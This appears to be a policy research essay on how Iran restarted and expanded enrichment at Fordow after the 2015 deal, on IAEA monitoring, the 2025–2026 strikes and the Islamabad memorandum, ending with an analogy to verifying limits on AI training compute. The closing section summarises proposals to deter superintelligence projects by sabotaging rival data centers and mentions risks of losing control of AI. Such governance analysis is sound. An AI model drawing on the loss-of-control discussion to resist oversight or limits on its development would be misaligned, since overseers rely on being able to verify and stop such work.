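Iran had more to gain, and its new buildings suggest that it took the research centre seriously. But the deal gave it little reason to hurry with the isotopes, and finishing the two isotope cascades would have required it to stop the two others that were still spinning. In the speech praising the cooperation, Salehi also said that those two cascades could easily be put to use. Less than three months later, Iran fed uranium into them, knowing that the isotope project was in the same room.

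Al-Monitor's *Russia exits nuclear conversion project, but stands by Iran* concluded that the project did not seem very important to any party to the deal, and that Iran had in effect decided to sacrifice it. The project's low importance is the most convincing explanation for the delays before 2019. The isotope plan had helped the negotiators agree on a future for Fordow in 2015, but after that none of them stood to lose much if the isotopes came late.

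## How quickly was the conversion undone?

Iran began enriching uranium at Fordow again four days after notifying the IAEA in November 2019, and it was using all 1,044 of the retained centrifuges in less than three months. It then took years to build a more powerful plant than the one it had dismantled, mostly with new machines. Iran told inspectors about nearly every step in advance.

### The warnings of 2015

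A month before the deal, Heinonen and Henderson (2015) warned in *How to Make Sure Iran's One-Year Nuclear Breakout Time Does Not Shrink* that Iran could return Fordow's 1,044 centrifuges to enriching uranium "in a short time regardless of technical or monitoring arrangements". David Albright had already objected that keeping centrifuges in the mountain would give Iran a head start.

Heinonen and Henderson also doubted that inspections would help quickly, because they thought almost any violation would take several months to establish. The IAEA and American agencies would first have to agree on the technical facts. Political leaders would then have to accept that judgement and persuade other governments.

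The officials who described the Fordow proposal to the Associated Press in March 2015 answered such fears by saying that inspectors would have access to the site and that it would have too few centrifuges to make a bomb's worth of uranium within a year. NIAC, an Iranian-American group that supported the deal, also relied on inspections in *The Deal Cuts Off Iran's Pathways to a Nuclear Weapon*, noting that they would cover Iran's enrichment plants, mines and centrifuge factories. In Brookings' *Debating the Iran nuclear deal*, a former American negotiator stressed that the deal would keep breakout time at a year or more for at least ten years.

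These positions were compatible, because Iran could restart the machines quickly and inspectors could still notice at once. The two sides disagreed about how much a quick restart would matter.

Albright and three colleagues repeated the warning in July 2019, four months before the restart. According to JNS's *Iranian nuclear facility ‘has never been repurposed’ as promised*, they wrote that everything needed to make weapons-grade uranium "could be quickly reconstituted" underground. Mosaic's *Iran Never Converted a Key Nuclear Weapons Site into a Civilian Facility* (2019) adds that they believed Iran did not intend to convert the plant. They based this partly on satellite images of new buildings above ground, where they thought Iran was improving its ability to make centrifuges.

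The claims about the equipment were correct, but the evidence about Iran's intentions was weaker. The deal had let Iran keep the cascades, so their presence did not show that Iran planned to enrich uranium with them.

### Restarting the retained machines

Iran began to abandon the deal's limits in May 2019, a year after the United States withdrew. The restart at Fordow was its fourth step. According to the IAEA, Iran asked in a letter of 5 November for inspectors to be at the plant the next day. They confirmed then that Iran had moved a cylinder of natural UF6 from Natanz to Fordow and connected it to two cascades. The cylinder's arrival already violated the ban on nuclear material there. Enrichment began on 9 November, according to the Arms Control Association's *New IAEA Report Details Iran’s Retaliatory Moves*.

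Iran used the two cascades, with 348 centrifuges in total, that the negotiators had let it keep spinning without uranium since Implementation Day. These needed the least preparation to take uranium, because they were still connected to the plant's feed pipe and Iran knew that the machines worked.

According to the Arms Control Association's *Iran Newly Breaches Nuclear Deal*, Iranian nuclear spokesman Kamalvandi at first said that 696 centrifuges would enrich uranium up to 4.5 percent and the other 348 would still be reserved for medical isotopes. But the IAEA found that all six cascades were enriching uranium by January 2020.

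Two of the six were the isotope cascades. Inspectors had found them unchanged on 6 November, so Iran must have reconnected them in less than three months. Removing their UF6 piping had been the most thorough physical change to any cascade that stayed at Fordow, but the pipes were still at the site, and refitting them delayed enrichment by weeks.

Iran next reversed another of the deal's precautions, the removal of the piping between cascades. In late 2020 its parliament passed a law ordering enrichment to 20 percent. Iran told the IAEA on 31 December that it would comply with the law at Fordow, according to the agency's *Iran Begins Enriching Uranium to 20 Percent at Fordow* (2021). On 4 January 2021 inspectors confirmed that Iran had rearranged the six cascades into three linked pairs and had begun enriching to 20 percent.

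Kamalvandi said Iran completed the switch in 12 hours, according to IRNA's *20% Uranium Enrichment Started in Fordow Facility* (2021). The IAEA's dates are consistent with his claim but don't confirm it. Iran could have prepared much of the work before it sent its letter, so the 12 hours may cover only the last stage. Even four days would be a short time to return the plant to the highest enrichment level it had reached before the deal.

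The small isotope experiment lasted slightly longer than the plan to convert whole cascades. In September 2020 Fordow still had 13 centrifuges for isotope research, which brought its total to 1,057, slightly above the deal's limit. The IAEA reported that by 23 January 2021 Iran had dismantled the main research set-up to make room for IR-6 centrifuges. One IR-1, in a separate position that Iran had declared for isotope work in 2018, was still there in February 2023, without uranium.

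At first this fast restart posed little direct danger. Starting from natural uranium, the first 348 machines would have needed about 17 years to make enough enriched uranium for one bomb, and all 1,044 would have needed almost six. Officials had told the Associated Press in 2015 that Fordow would have too few machines, and they were right as long as the deal's other limits held.

Iran was already exceeding those limits. Its stockpile of enriched uranium passed the deal's cap, equal to about 203 kg of uranium, on 1 July 2019 and had reached about 2,105 kg by late August 2020. Once Iran also had enough 20 percent enriched uranium to feed into them, the same centrifuges would need only months to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for a bomb.

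### Outgrowing the old plant

Iran told the IAEA in January 2021 that it would add two more cascades at Fordow, and a few days later confirmed that these would be IR-6s. The first began enriching in November 2021, according to *Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring Report* (Albright, Burkhard and Stricker, 2022). Iran began feeding uranium into the second on 7 July 2022, and the IAEA confirmed this two days later. Iran therefore took ten months to get the first cascade of new machines running in an empty part of the hall and about 17 months for the second, far longer than it took to restart the old machines.

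In November 2022 Iran announced a much larger expansion. It would enrich to 60 percent at Fordow, as it had at Natanz since April 2021, and install 14 more IR-6 cascades. Six would replace the IR-1s, and eight would go into the wing that Iran had emptied under the deal. When inspectors visited on 22 November, Iran was enriching to 60 percent and had started to refit the empty wing. The IAEA noted that Iran had brought the centrifuge mounting blocks back from storage at Natanz.

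The table shows estimates of how the plant's capacity changed. Albright and colleagues put an IR-6 cascade at about 600 SWU a year, or roughly 3.7 SWU per machine. Their institute has elsewhere given a much higher figure of 6.5 SWU per machine, so the estimates in the last three rows may be too low.

| Date | Centrifuges enriching uranium | Estimated SWU a year | Highest declared enrichment |
|---|---|---|---|
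| October 2015 | About 700 IR-1s | 630 | 5 percent |
| 9 November 2019 | 348 IR-1s | 310 | 4.5 percent |
| January 2020 | 1,044 IR-1s | 940 | 4.5 percent |
| January 2021 | 1,044 IR-1s | 940 | 20 percent |
| August 2022 | 1,044 IR-1s and 332 IR-6s | 2,170 | 20 percent |
| November 2022 | 1,044 IR-1s and 332 IR-6s | 2,170 | 60 percent |
| May 2025 | 1,044 IR-1s and 1,220 IR-6s | 5,450 | 60 percent |

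Iran passed Fordow's 2015 level of enrichment in January 2020, when it had six cascades enriching uranium instead of four. It took longer to pass the capacity of the plant's original design, which would have had 2,976 IR-1 centrifuges and a capacity of about 2,680 SWU. Fordow exceeded that in the summer of 2022 by the higher estimate for the IR-6, but by the lower estimate it did so only after the emptied wing began enriching, at some point between March 2023 and May 2025.

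In May 2025 Fordow had roughly twice its original design capacity, and more capacity than the deal had allowed at Natanz (about 4,550 SWU). The IAEA counted six IR-1 and seven IR-6 cascades in operation on 28 May. Three more IR-6 cascades were installed but not yet enriching, and Iran had still not replaced any of the IR-1s.

Output of highly enriched uranium grew even faster than capacity. In its first 12 weeks of enriching to 60 percent, Fordow made 18.9 kg of UF6 at that level, or about 7 kg a month. Between February and May 2025 it made more than 50 kg a month with almost the same number of centrifuges. This was mainly because in December 2024 Iran began feeding those cascades uranium already enriched to 20 percent.

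By weight of uranium, this came to over 34 kg a month. About 42 kg at 60 percent is enough for one bomb if enriched further, so Fordow was producing enough for one every five to six weeks. Since November 2022 it had made 432.3 kg of UF6 at 60 percent, enough for about seven bombs. Iran could increase production this sharply because it had accumulated a large stock of 20 percent uranium. The deal's limits on the stockpile and enrichment level would have prevented this whether or not centrifuges stayed at Fordow.

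Albright and his colleagues described Iran's breakout time as zero as early as September 2022, because they thought a bomb could use 60 percent uranium directly. If breakout means producing 90 percent uranium, they estimated it would take a few weeks. By either definition, Iran was by then much closer to breakout than the one year the deal was meant to ensure.

### How soon inspectors noticed

The table shows how early Iran told the IAEA about each step and when inspectors confirmed it.

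| Step at Fordow | Date of Iran's notice | Start | IAEA confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return of uranium | 5 November 2019 | 6 November | 6 November |
| Enrichment to 20 percent | 31 December 2020 | 4 January 2021 | 4 January |
| Second IR-6 cascade | 6 July 2022 | 7 July | 9 July |
| Enrichment to 60 percent | 19 November 2022 | 21 November | 22 November |
| Undeclared change to the IR-6 cascades | None beforehand | 16 January 2023 | 21 January |

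Inspectors had little to detect in the first four steps. Iran was using enrichment to put pressure on the other parties, so it had good reason to act openly. In January 2021, inspectors even had to be at Fordow to remove the agency's seal from the cylinder of uranium that Iran was about to use, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA confined to 'piecemeal' updates from Iran, says Grossi*. These dates show that the IAEA could confirm an announced violation within days, but they are weak evidence of how well it would have caught a hidden one.

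January 2023 was a better test. Inspectors made unannounced visits on the 16th and 21st, and on the second visit they found that Iran had connected its two IR-6 cascades in a substantially different way from the one it had declared. Iran then told the IAEA that it had made the change on the 16th, after the first visit. The agency considered this a breach of Iran's safeguards agreement, which required notice before any such change.

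Iran rejected the finding. The head of its atomic energy organisation said that the inspector had made a mistake and that Iran had explained the matter immediately, according to International Crisis Group. In a formal reply that the IAEA circulated, Iran accused the agency of turning an inspector's misunderstanding of a routine technical matter into a political dispute. But on 25 January Iran had given the agency updated design information that reflected the new arrangement, so the change was real. What remained in dispute was whether Iran should have declared the change before making it.

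The day after finding the change, inspectors took environmental samples at the point where enriched uranium leaves the cascades. The samples contained particles enriched to as much as 83.7 percent, close to weapons grade and far above the declared 60 percent. In a letter of 20 February, Iran blamed "unintended fluctuations" in enrichment, which it said might have occurred when it began making 60 percent uranium or while replacing a feed cylinder.

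On 26 February inspectors sampled the cylinder that had been collecting the product since November. Its contents were still enriched to no more than 60 percent. This supports Iran's explanation, because a large amount of 84 percent uranium would have raised the average. However, the test could not rule out a short period of higher enrichment, deliberate or not. Particles show what level the uranium reached but very little about how much there was. The IAEA was still discussing their origin with Iran on 28 February.

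The IAEA had found the change within five days. Heinonen had once estimated that the first results of environmental sampling would take at least two months, but Iran was already replying to the results 29 days after inspectors took the samples. Establishing the violation took less than the several months that Heinonen and Henderson had predicted. The agency concluded that the episode showed it could detect and report changes at Iran's nuclear facilities in time, which was a fair judgement for Fordow.

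Iran agreed to more frequent and more intensive inspections, but it continued to enrich uranium to 60 percent. Other governments knew what was happening at Fordow for more than five years and failed to get the uranium out through sanctions or diplomacy before the United States bombed the site in June 2025.

### What inspectors lost in February 2021

On 23 February 2021 Iran stopped applying the deal's remaining monitoring measures, including the Additional Protocol. It also stopped following the rule requiring early notice of new nuclear facilities, though the IAEA said Iran could not lawfully suspend that rule on its own.

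The most direct loss at Fordow was the inspectors' right to daily access. They still visited regularly and could arrive with no more than two hours' notice. If they had visited daily in January 2023, they would probably have found the change on the 17th. The agency also lost data from its electronic seals and enrichment monitors.

The IAEA lost more oversight outside the known enrichment plants. It could no longer check how many rotors and bellows Iran made, whether stored centrifuges were still there, or how much uranium ore concentrate Iran produced. Under a temporary arrangement, the agency's cameras kept recording, but Iran held the data. In June 2022, at Iran's request, the agency removed 27 cameras and its other monitoring equipment.

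By 2023 the IAEA could not rule out that Iran had made far more centrifuges than inspectors had seen. In May 2025 it reported that it would not be able to restore its continuous record of Iran's centrifuges. Inspectors could still describe in detail what Iran was doing at Fordow, but without that record they had lost much of their ability to tell whether it was equipping a similar plant somewhere else.

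### Would removing every machine have helped?

Iran restarted Fordow after the United States had left the deal and restored sanctions. The speed of the restart shows how reversible the conversion was, but not whether Iran would have kept to the deal if the United States had stayed. Iran kept uranium out of the plant for 18 months after the withdrawal, which suggests that it was not simply waiting for a pretext. But the cascades it had kept there gave it a convenient way to retaliate.

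Iran argued that its own violations could be undone too. In January 2021 it called its measures "fully reversible" if all the other parties complied, according to SpaceWar. This was plausible for the equipment, since Iran had dismantled most of the plant in about nine weeks before Implementation Day. But Iran could not give up the experience it had gained with IR-6s and 60 percent enrichment, or restore the inspectors' missing records.

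If the deal had required Iran to remove all 1,044 centrifuges in 2016, Iran could not have started enriching at Fordow within four days, because it would first have had to bring in machines, install them and connect their piping. One of the six powers assumed that Iran could install two cascades a month, so refilling six would have taken three months. Iran's actual work was slower. The first IR-6 cascade took ten months, and three months after Iran brought the mounting blocks back to the emptied wing, it had still not begun installing centrifuges there. These times are only a rough guide because Iran may not have been hurrying in either case, but full removal would probably have delayed a restart by several months.

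Emptying the halls would also have made a secret restart harder. Because the cascades stayed in place, Iran only had to bring in uranium. Otherwise, it would also have had to move hundreds of centrifuges into the mountain, and inspectors who found even one would have had evidence of a violation before any uranium arrived.

The benefit of removing the old IR-1s would have been much smaller by May 2025. IR-6s then provided more than four fifths of Fordow's estimated capacity, and none of them had been among the machines that Iran kept there in 2016. Removing the IR-1s would not have stopped Iran from making and installing new centrifuges at Fordow after it abandoned the deal.

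Some critics wanted stricter treatment of the machines that Iran did remove. In 2015, The Tower quoted Albright's view that Iran should ideally destroy its surplus centrifuges, since it could otherwise reinstall them. JINSA wanted the equipment in remote storage under IAEA control. The return of the mounting blocks from Natanz shows their concern was reasonable. Destroying the stored equipment would have forced Iran to replace more of it, but Iran would still have had its centrifuge factories and the halls inside the mountain.

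Iran would also have been much less likely to accept the deal if it had required an empty plant. The powers had asked for roughly that in 2012 and failed to get it. Because the machines left at Fordow were few and old, a delay of some months was probably not worth losing the whole agreement. A less demanding improvement would have been to make Iran stop all four spare cascades at once and store the isotope cascades' UF6 piping away from Fordow, neither of which would have required it to give up any centrifuges.

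## What happened to Fordow and other buried sites after the limits lapsed?

American bombers struck Fordow on 22 June 2025, and there is no sign that Iran has enriched uranium there since. But Iran has not let inspectors back to check. It has also declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan without showing the IAEA where it is, and has dug a deep complex near Natanz that inspectors have never visited.

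### The strike on Fordow

Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined nine days later. American B-2s dropped 30,000-pound GBU-57 bombs on Iran's two main enrichment plants, according to Al-Monitor's *Iran’s Pickaxe mountain tests limits of Trump’s military options* (2026). General Dan Caine, chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, said at Pentagon briefings that week that seven aircraft dropped 14 bombs, 12 of them on Fordow, with six aimed at each of two ventilation shafts.

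Iran had capped the shafts with concrete a few days earlier. By Caine's account, the first bomb at each shaft broke the cap, the next four went down the shaft and exploded inside, and the sixth was a reserve in case an earlier one failed. The bombs therefore did not have to break through the full thickness of the mountain. Caine said blast and pressure travelling through the tunnels did most of the damage. Centrifuges tolerate very little vibration, and Grossi concluded within days that those at Fordow no longer worked, although nobody from the IAEA had seen them.

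American officials disagreed about the results of the strikes. President Trump said they had obliterated Iran's enrichment plants. In an early assessment that leaked to the press, the Defense Intelligence Agency found that the strikes had closed tunnel entrances without collapsing the underground halls, and had set the nuclear programme back by only a few months. The agency had low confidence in that estimate. CIA director John Ratcliffe said Iran would need years to rebuild several key facilities, and in early July the Pentagon put the delay at one to two years.

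These estimates partly measured different things. The bombs could have wrecked every centrifuge at Fordow but delayed a weapon by only months if Iran had kept its uranium enriched to 60 percent and a few working cascades elsewhere.

Outsiders still know little about the plant. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the strikes destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants known to be operating at the time. JINSA's *How the MOU's "Nuclear Status Quo" Negates a Good Iran Deal* presumes that Fordow is inoperable, with its centrifuges buried in rubble. JINSA also believes that Iran's 20 percent uranium, roughly enough for two bombs, is inside Fordow and Isfahan. If so, the plant is probably inoperable but contains nuclear material, which the 2015 rule banned there. In November 2026, officials were still arguing about the damage to Iran's nuclear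 sites, according to International Business Times' *Iran says its enriched uranium will stay in the country* (2026).

### The end of the deal and the war of 2026

The deal's limits legally ended a few months after the strike, long after Iran had stopped observing them. On 28 August 2025, Britain, France and Germany triggered "snapback", a procedure in the Security Council resolution that had endorsed the deal. They maintain that this restored, a month later, older UN resolutions requiring Iran to suspend all enrichment. Iran, Russia and China called the move invalid. On 18 October, the expiry date set in 2015 for the endorsing resolution, Iran declared that all the deal's nuclear restrictions had ended.

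The European governments now held that Iran could not enrich uranium anywhere, while Iran recognised no limit on where it could do so. Under either position, there was no longer a special rule for Fordow or a right of daily access to the site, more than five years before the 2015 ban on enrichment there was due to end.

Inspectors had already lost most of their access in practice. Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA after the June 2025 strikes. It later readmitted inspectors to undamaged sites but kept them out of the bombed ones, citing security (Arms Control Association, *The Trump Administration Must Prioritize Verification in Iran Talks*). On 27 February 2026, the agency reported that it had lost "continuity of knowledge" of Iran's enriched uranium, meaning its record of where the material was had a gap it could not fill remotely.

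The United States and Israel attacked Iran again the next day. Trump had used the uncertainty about the nuclear programme as part of his justification, according to the Arms Control Association. Its director had warned two days earlier, in *Trump’s Chaotic and Reckless Iran Nuclear Policy* (Kimball, 2026), that new strikes would be counterproductive for non-proliferation.

The new war killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, but did much less damage to the nuclear programme. The Arms Control Association's *Assessing the Islamabad MOU and the U.S.-Iran Nuclear Negotiations* (2026) concludes that the attacks did not fundamentally change the programme's condition, and that key materials and technology had survived the 2025 strikes. The association opposed both the 2025 strikes and the new war. JINSA, which is much more sympathetic to military pressure, lists further damage, including from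 strikes on suspected weapons research sites in March 2026. But it also believes that the enriched uranium survived and is mostly trapped underground.

The most important part of that stock is 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60 percent, enough for about ten bombs if Iran enriched it further. According to RFE/RL, Grossi said in March 2026 that more than 200 kg of it was still in tunnels at Isfahan and that some was at Natanz. No inspector has been able to confirm this.

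### The plant at Isfahan

Iran told the IAEA about the Isfahan Fuel Enrichment Plant on 12 June 2025. Inspectors planned to visit on 13 June, the day the Israeli bombing began. In a confidential report of 13 November 2026, the IAEA says it does not know the plant's "exact location, status for safeguards purposes or whether it contains nuclear material" (quoted in Reuters, *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says*, 2026).

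Diplomats told Reuters they believe the plant is in the Isfahan tunnel network, which was targeted in 2025, though one senior diplomat said its location remained unknown. JINSA thinks the plant escaped attack. Both accounts could be true, because the strikes that closed the tunnel entrances may not have reached a hall deep inside.

If the diplomats are right, Iran has an enrichment plant in the same complex as much of its 60 percent uranium. In its November report, the IAEA also noted regular vehicle traffic around the tunnel entrance and asked for access as soon as possible to count the material. Arms Control Association's *Trump Casts Doubt on Iran Talks* (2026) says the agency presumably fears that Iran could be moving uranium towards the plant. Traffic alone is weak evidence of such a move, because repairs or tighter security would also bring vehicles.

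Even a small plant would be dangerous with this material. Uranium at 60 percent has already had about 97 percent of the enrichment work needed to reach 90 percent. With tails of 0.4 percent, enriching enough of it to 90 percent for one bomb would take only about 120 SWU. One cascade of 166 IR-6 centrifuges could do that in six to eleven weeks, depending on which estimate of the machine's capacity is right. Iran had installed ten such cascades at Fordow by May 2025. There is no public evidence that the Isfahan plant has even one, but inspectors cannot rule it out.

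The plant is partly known, but Iran has not properly declared it. Iran says it suspended the early-notice rule in 2021, and the older version requires design information only six months before nuclear material arrives. The Arms Control Association warned that Iran could use the later deadline to rebuild nuclear facilities in secret and, if caught, say that it had not yet needed to report them. Iran made a similar argument about Fordow in 2009. Inspectors were inside Fordow about five weeks after Iran's letter, but they have been waiting almost 18 months to enter the Isfahan plant.

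### Pickaxe Mountain

Pickaxe Mountain is a peak just south of the Natanz enrichment site. In September 2020 Salehi said that Iran was building a centrifuge hall in the mountains near Natanz to replace an above-ground workshop that apparent sabotage had wrecked. Iran now denies that Pickaxe is a nuclear site, according to Naharnet's *Iran nuclear chief says supreme leader has not allowed nuclear talks* (2026). Both statements could be true only in a narrow sense, for example if the complex has never contained uranium.

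American and Israeli officials say Iran has moved thousands of centrifuges into the mountain, RFE/RL reports. No independent source has confirmed this, and both governments have been arguing for an attack on the site. Satellite images are better evidence that Iran values the site, because they showed construction increasing between the 2025 and 2026 wars, according to JINSA.

Pickaxe may not be much deeper than Fordow. RFE/RL reports an estimated depth of 80 to 100 metres in granite, only slightly more than the common estimate for Fordow. But the Pentagon does not seem to be relying on its existing bombs. Al-Monitor reported in September 2026 that a Pentagon agency had hurried to test munitions that might penetrate further than the GBU-57.

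In late October Trump said the United States still had to "take care of" Pickaxe and could do so very quickly. Mohammad Eslami, Salehi's successor as head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, replied on 7 December that the Americans could hit the mountain "until they die".

| | Fordow | Isfahan plant | Pickaxe Mountain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declared to the IAEA | September 2009 | 12 June 2025 | No |
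| Inspections | None since the June 2025 strikes | None ever | None ever |
| Attacked | June 2025 | Unclear | Apparently not |
| Possible contents | Wrecked centrifuges and 20 percent uranium | Unknown, but probably close to 60 percent uranium | Centrifuges, according to American and Israeli officials |

Grossi told a meeting of the IAEA's board in November 2026 that the agency had inspected only the undamaged Bushehr power plant in the previous quarter. According to Murphy, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" and said there was no technical obstacle to visiting the bombed sites. Iran's foreign ministry blamed the attacks for Iran's dispute with the agency and called the IAEA's reporting one-sided.

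Iran has a real security concern, because an inspection report would also show the United States and Israel what their bombs missed. But Iran's safeguards agreement still requires inspections, and keeping inspectors out has not protected the country. The second attack came eight months after the American strike on Fordow, while the bombed sites were closed to inspectors.

### The Islamabad memorandum

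Pakistan helped broker a ceasefire in April 2026 and then mediated a broader agreement. Trump and Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, signed the Islamabad memorandum on 17 June. The memorandum's 14 paragraphs declared an end to the war, provided for shipping to resume through the Strait of Hormuz and gave the two governments 60 days to negotiate a final deal, according to NPR's *Read the full text of Trump's preliminary U.S.-Iran agreement* (2026).

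Only two paragraphs set terms for the nuclear programme. In paragraph 8, Iran repeated that it would not acquire nuclear weapons, and the parties agreed to settle the future of its enriched uranium. At a minimum, Iran would dilute the uranium on site under IAEA supervision. The parties left enrichment to the final deal. In paragraph 9, Iran agreed to "maintain the current status quo of its nuclear program" in the meantime.

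The full text, also in Iran Watch's *Islamabad Memorandum of Understanding* (2026), does not mention Fordow, Natanz, Isfahan or any other nuclear facility. It does not define the status quo or give inspectors access to verify it. A later "executive mechanism" was supposed to monitor the memorandum as a whole. By contrast, the 2015 negotiators had specified which pipes Iran had to remove from which cascades at Fordow.

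James Acton, a nuclear policy specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, thought this vagueness could wreck the agreement. In *The Latest Iran Deal Ignores the Lessons of the Past* (Acton, 2026), he recalls that Iran agreed with three European governments in 2003 to suspend "all uranium enrichment" activities. Iran believed it could still make centrifuge parts and UF6, the Europeans disagreed, and that agreement collapsed within a year. A second agreement failed in 2005 because the two sides disagreed about what "objective guarantees" of peaceful use would require.

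Acton gives an example of how the same thing could happen with the status quo. Iran had been cleaning up and securing its bombed sites. If it dug out buried uranium and called this environmental protection, the United States would consider it a violation, but nothing in the memorandum would settle the dispute. The traffic at Isfahan in November raised nearly the same problem, though the memorandum had collapsed by then.

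Even critics of the memorandum read the freeze differently. JINSA's *Reversal of Fortunes* (2026) took it as a commitment to "no enrichment-related activity" for 60 days and called this perhaps the best thing about the agreement. In a separate paper on the status quo, JINSA feared that Iran might interpret the phrase to include any secret work already under way at Pickaxe or Isfahan, in which case a freeze would protect the activity that most worried the United States. JINSA wanted inspectors to return before nuclear talks went ahead and Washington to treat any enrichment-related activity at or around the declared sites as a violation.

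Lincy and Caves (2026), in *The U.S.-Iran MoU*, objected that the freeze required Iran to give up almost nothing, since its nuclear programme had shown little activity since June 2025. The 2013 interim agreement had required Iran to dilute half of its 20 percent enriched uranium immediately, whereas the new memorandum left the whole stockpile untouched until a final deal.

The Arms Control Association defended the memorandum as "flawed but welcome". It acknowledged that the text did not block Iran's routes to a bomb, but valued an end to the fighting and a chance to negotiate limits that inspectors could verify. Acton also preferred carrying out the memorandum to restarting the war. The Trump administration's defence was weaker. An unnamed official said people should not "read too much into the language", because the understandings between the two sides mattered more.

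Negotiators had a practical reason not to list facilities in June 2026, since neither the IAEA nor, probably, the United States knew exactly what Iran still had. In *The Nuclear Question*, Dolzikova, a researcher at the British think tank RUSI, argued that negotiators would need an extensive survey of the programme before they could set future limits. But she pointed out that the memorandum could have banned all enrichment, or any repair or advance of the programme, during the talks. Neither ban would have required a complete list of sites. A ban on moving enriched uranium would have been equally simple, and satellites could have given at least some warning of a violation at Isfahan.

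The nuclear clauses did not get a proper test because the agreement broke down over shipping. About two weeks after the announcement, the United States accused Iran of drone attacks on two vessels in the Strait of Hormuz and retaliated, according to *Fighting Mars U.S.-Iranian Pledges to End War, Restart Nuclear Talks* (Davenport, 2026). Argus Media dates the memorandum's collapse to early July and attributes it to the dispute over control of the strait. Vague wording may also have contributed, since the text left the strait's future administration to later talks. Iran then suspended its commitments, as Aaj TV's *Iran suspends Islamabad MoU after US strikes* reported, and the 60 days ran out on 17 August without a final deal.

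By late November the talks had stalled. Washington wanted written guarantees that Iran would eliminate its enriched uranium and not resume enrichment, according to webindia123's *Iran-US negotiations stalled over uranium enrichment dispute, mediators warn of renewed conflict* (2026). Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, was willing to discuss the uranium enriched to 60 percent but not to send it abroad. The two sides had been somewhat closer in June, when Trump suggested he could accept a 15-year suspension of enrichment and Iran wanted a shorter one, according to Davenport.

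Trump said on 12 November that the United States did not need a deal, and he moved Vice President JD Vance, who had been leading the diplomacy, to domestic issues. Messages continued to pass through Qatar and Pakistan. But on 7 December Eslami said that the new supreme leader, Mojtaba Khamenei, had not permitted nuclear negotiations, according to Naharnet.

### Can bombs replace a site rule?

The bombing of Fordow apparently ended enrichment there in one night, after diplomacy had failed to do so since 2019. The plant seems to have been idle in the 17 months since the strike. The mountain above it therefore gave at most partial protection.

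However, a more powerful bomb would help only if planners knew where to aim it, and the United States knew Fordow unusually well. Caine said that American specialists had studied the site since 2009, and the plan depended on knowing exactly where the ventilation shafts were. IAEA inspectors had also reported regularly on the machines inside. American intelligence may know more about Isfahan and Pickaxe than the IAEA does, but it has no inspection reports to check its information against.

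Under the 2015 deal, inspectors could check daily that Fordow held no uranium. Since the bombing, nobody can say how much is in the plant or whether Iran could recover it. This uncertainty matters more than the condition of Fordow's centrifuges, because a small plant elsewhere could finish enriching the uranium already enriched to 60 percent within weeks.

Some of these problems predate the strikes. Iran had ended much of the IAEA's monitoring in 2021, started tunnelling near Natanz years earlier, and declared the Isfahan plant the day before the first bombs fell. After June 2025, it ended the remaining inspections at its enrichment plants and sped up construction at Pickaxe. Iran was already moving underground when it only feared an attack, and being attacked gave it more reason to continue.

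A new agreement would therefore have to cover Isfahan and Pickaxe as well as Fordow. It would need the 2015 deal's wider limits on where Iran could enrich, its procedure for suspect sites, and an early visit to each buried site to find out what is there.

Pickaxe would be a sensible place to start. If the complex is not nuclear, as Iran says, Iran would lose nothing by agreeing to keep uranium and centrifuges out. Letting inspectors in would be harder, because what they learned about the tunnels could help someone bomb the site. Sanctions relief was enough to secure the Fordow rule in 2015, but after two attacks Iran also wants assurances against a third. The Islamabad memorandum's promise not to attack lasted about two weeks.

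## What would a similar rule for a protected AI data center have to say?

Proposals for international agreements on AI usually limit chips and computation, much as the 2015 deal limited centrifuges and uranium, but they contain few rules about where the chips can be. A rule modelled on Fordow could keep large groups of AI chips out of bunkers and mountains, where other governments would struggle to stop a violation. It would have to ban the chips themselves from these sites, whatever their use, because operators can probably switch most of them from a permitted use to a forbidden one just by changing the software.

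### Counting chips and computation

Developers train an AI model by running large amounts of data through it and adjusting its parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour. Using the finished model to answer requests is called inference. Training and inference both run on specialised chips such as Nvidia's H100, and the largest data centers hold the equivalent of more than 100,000 H100s. Training is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are individual steps of arithmetic.

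One detailed proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that wants to prevent superintelligence, meaning AI much better than humans at all cognitive tasks, until people know how to build it safely. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those above 10²². Some existing models already exceed the higher limit, including the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, which took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training. They concede that governments do not yet have the political will for such a treaty.

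Under their assumptions about chip efficiency, 16 H100s would need 7.3 days to reach the monitoring threshold and two years to reach the banned level. The table scales those figures up and adds a run a thousand times larger than the ban allows. In practice, very large clusters would be somewhat slower because they lose some efficiency.

| H100-equivalents | Time to 10²² FLOP (monitoring) | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP (ban) | Time to 10²⁷ FLOP |
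|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 7 days | 2 years | 2,000 years |
| 1,000 | 3 hours | 12 days | 32 years |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 28 hours | 3 years |
| 100,000 | Under 2 minutes | 3 hours | 4 months |

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda, uses the term breakout time for the period a state would need to carry out prohibited AI work. As with uranium enrichment, this time doesn't depend on whether the equipment is in a warehouse or inside a mountain. Protection matters when other governments rely on being able to disable the chips before the work is finished.

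### Sabotage as deterrence

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang make the best-known case for keeping data centers vulnerable. They argue that no great power would accept a rival's attempt to build superintelligence, since the rival might dominate everyone else or lose control of the system. Other states would spy on the project, tamper with its training and, if that failed, attack its cooling or power supply with cyberweapons. As a last resort, they might bomb the data center. Because each power could do this to the others, each would have reason to hold back from such an attempt. Hendrycks and colleagues call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

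A data center that rivals could not destroy would weaken the threat. Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that a state could build one in time. They estimate that an underground data center would take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one and could cost several hundred billion dollars in total. Cooling the chips would be very difficult, and adding new ones later would be even harder. Rivals could also sabotage the site during construction, recruit insiders or threaten something else the owner valued.

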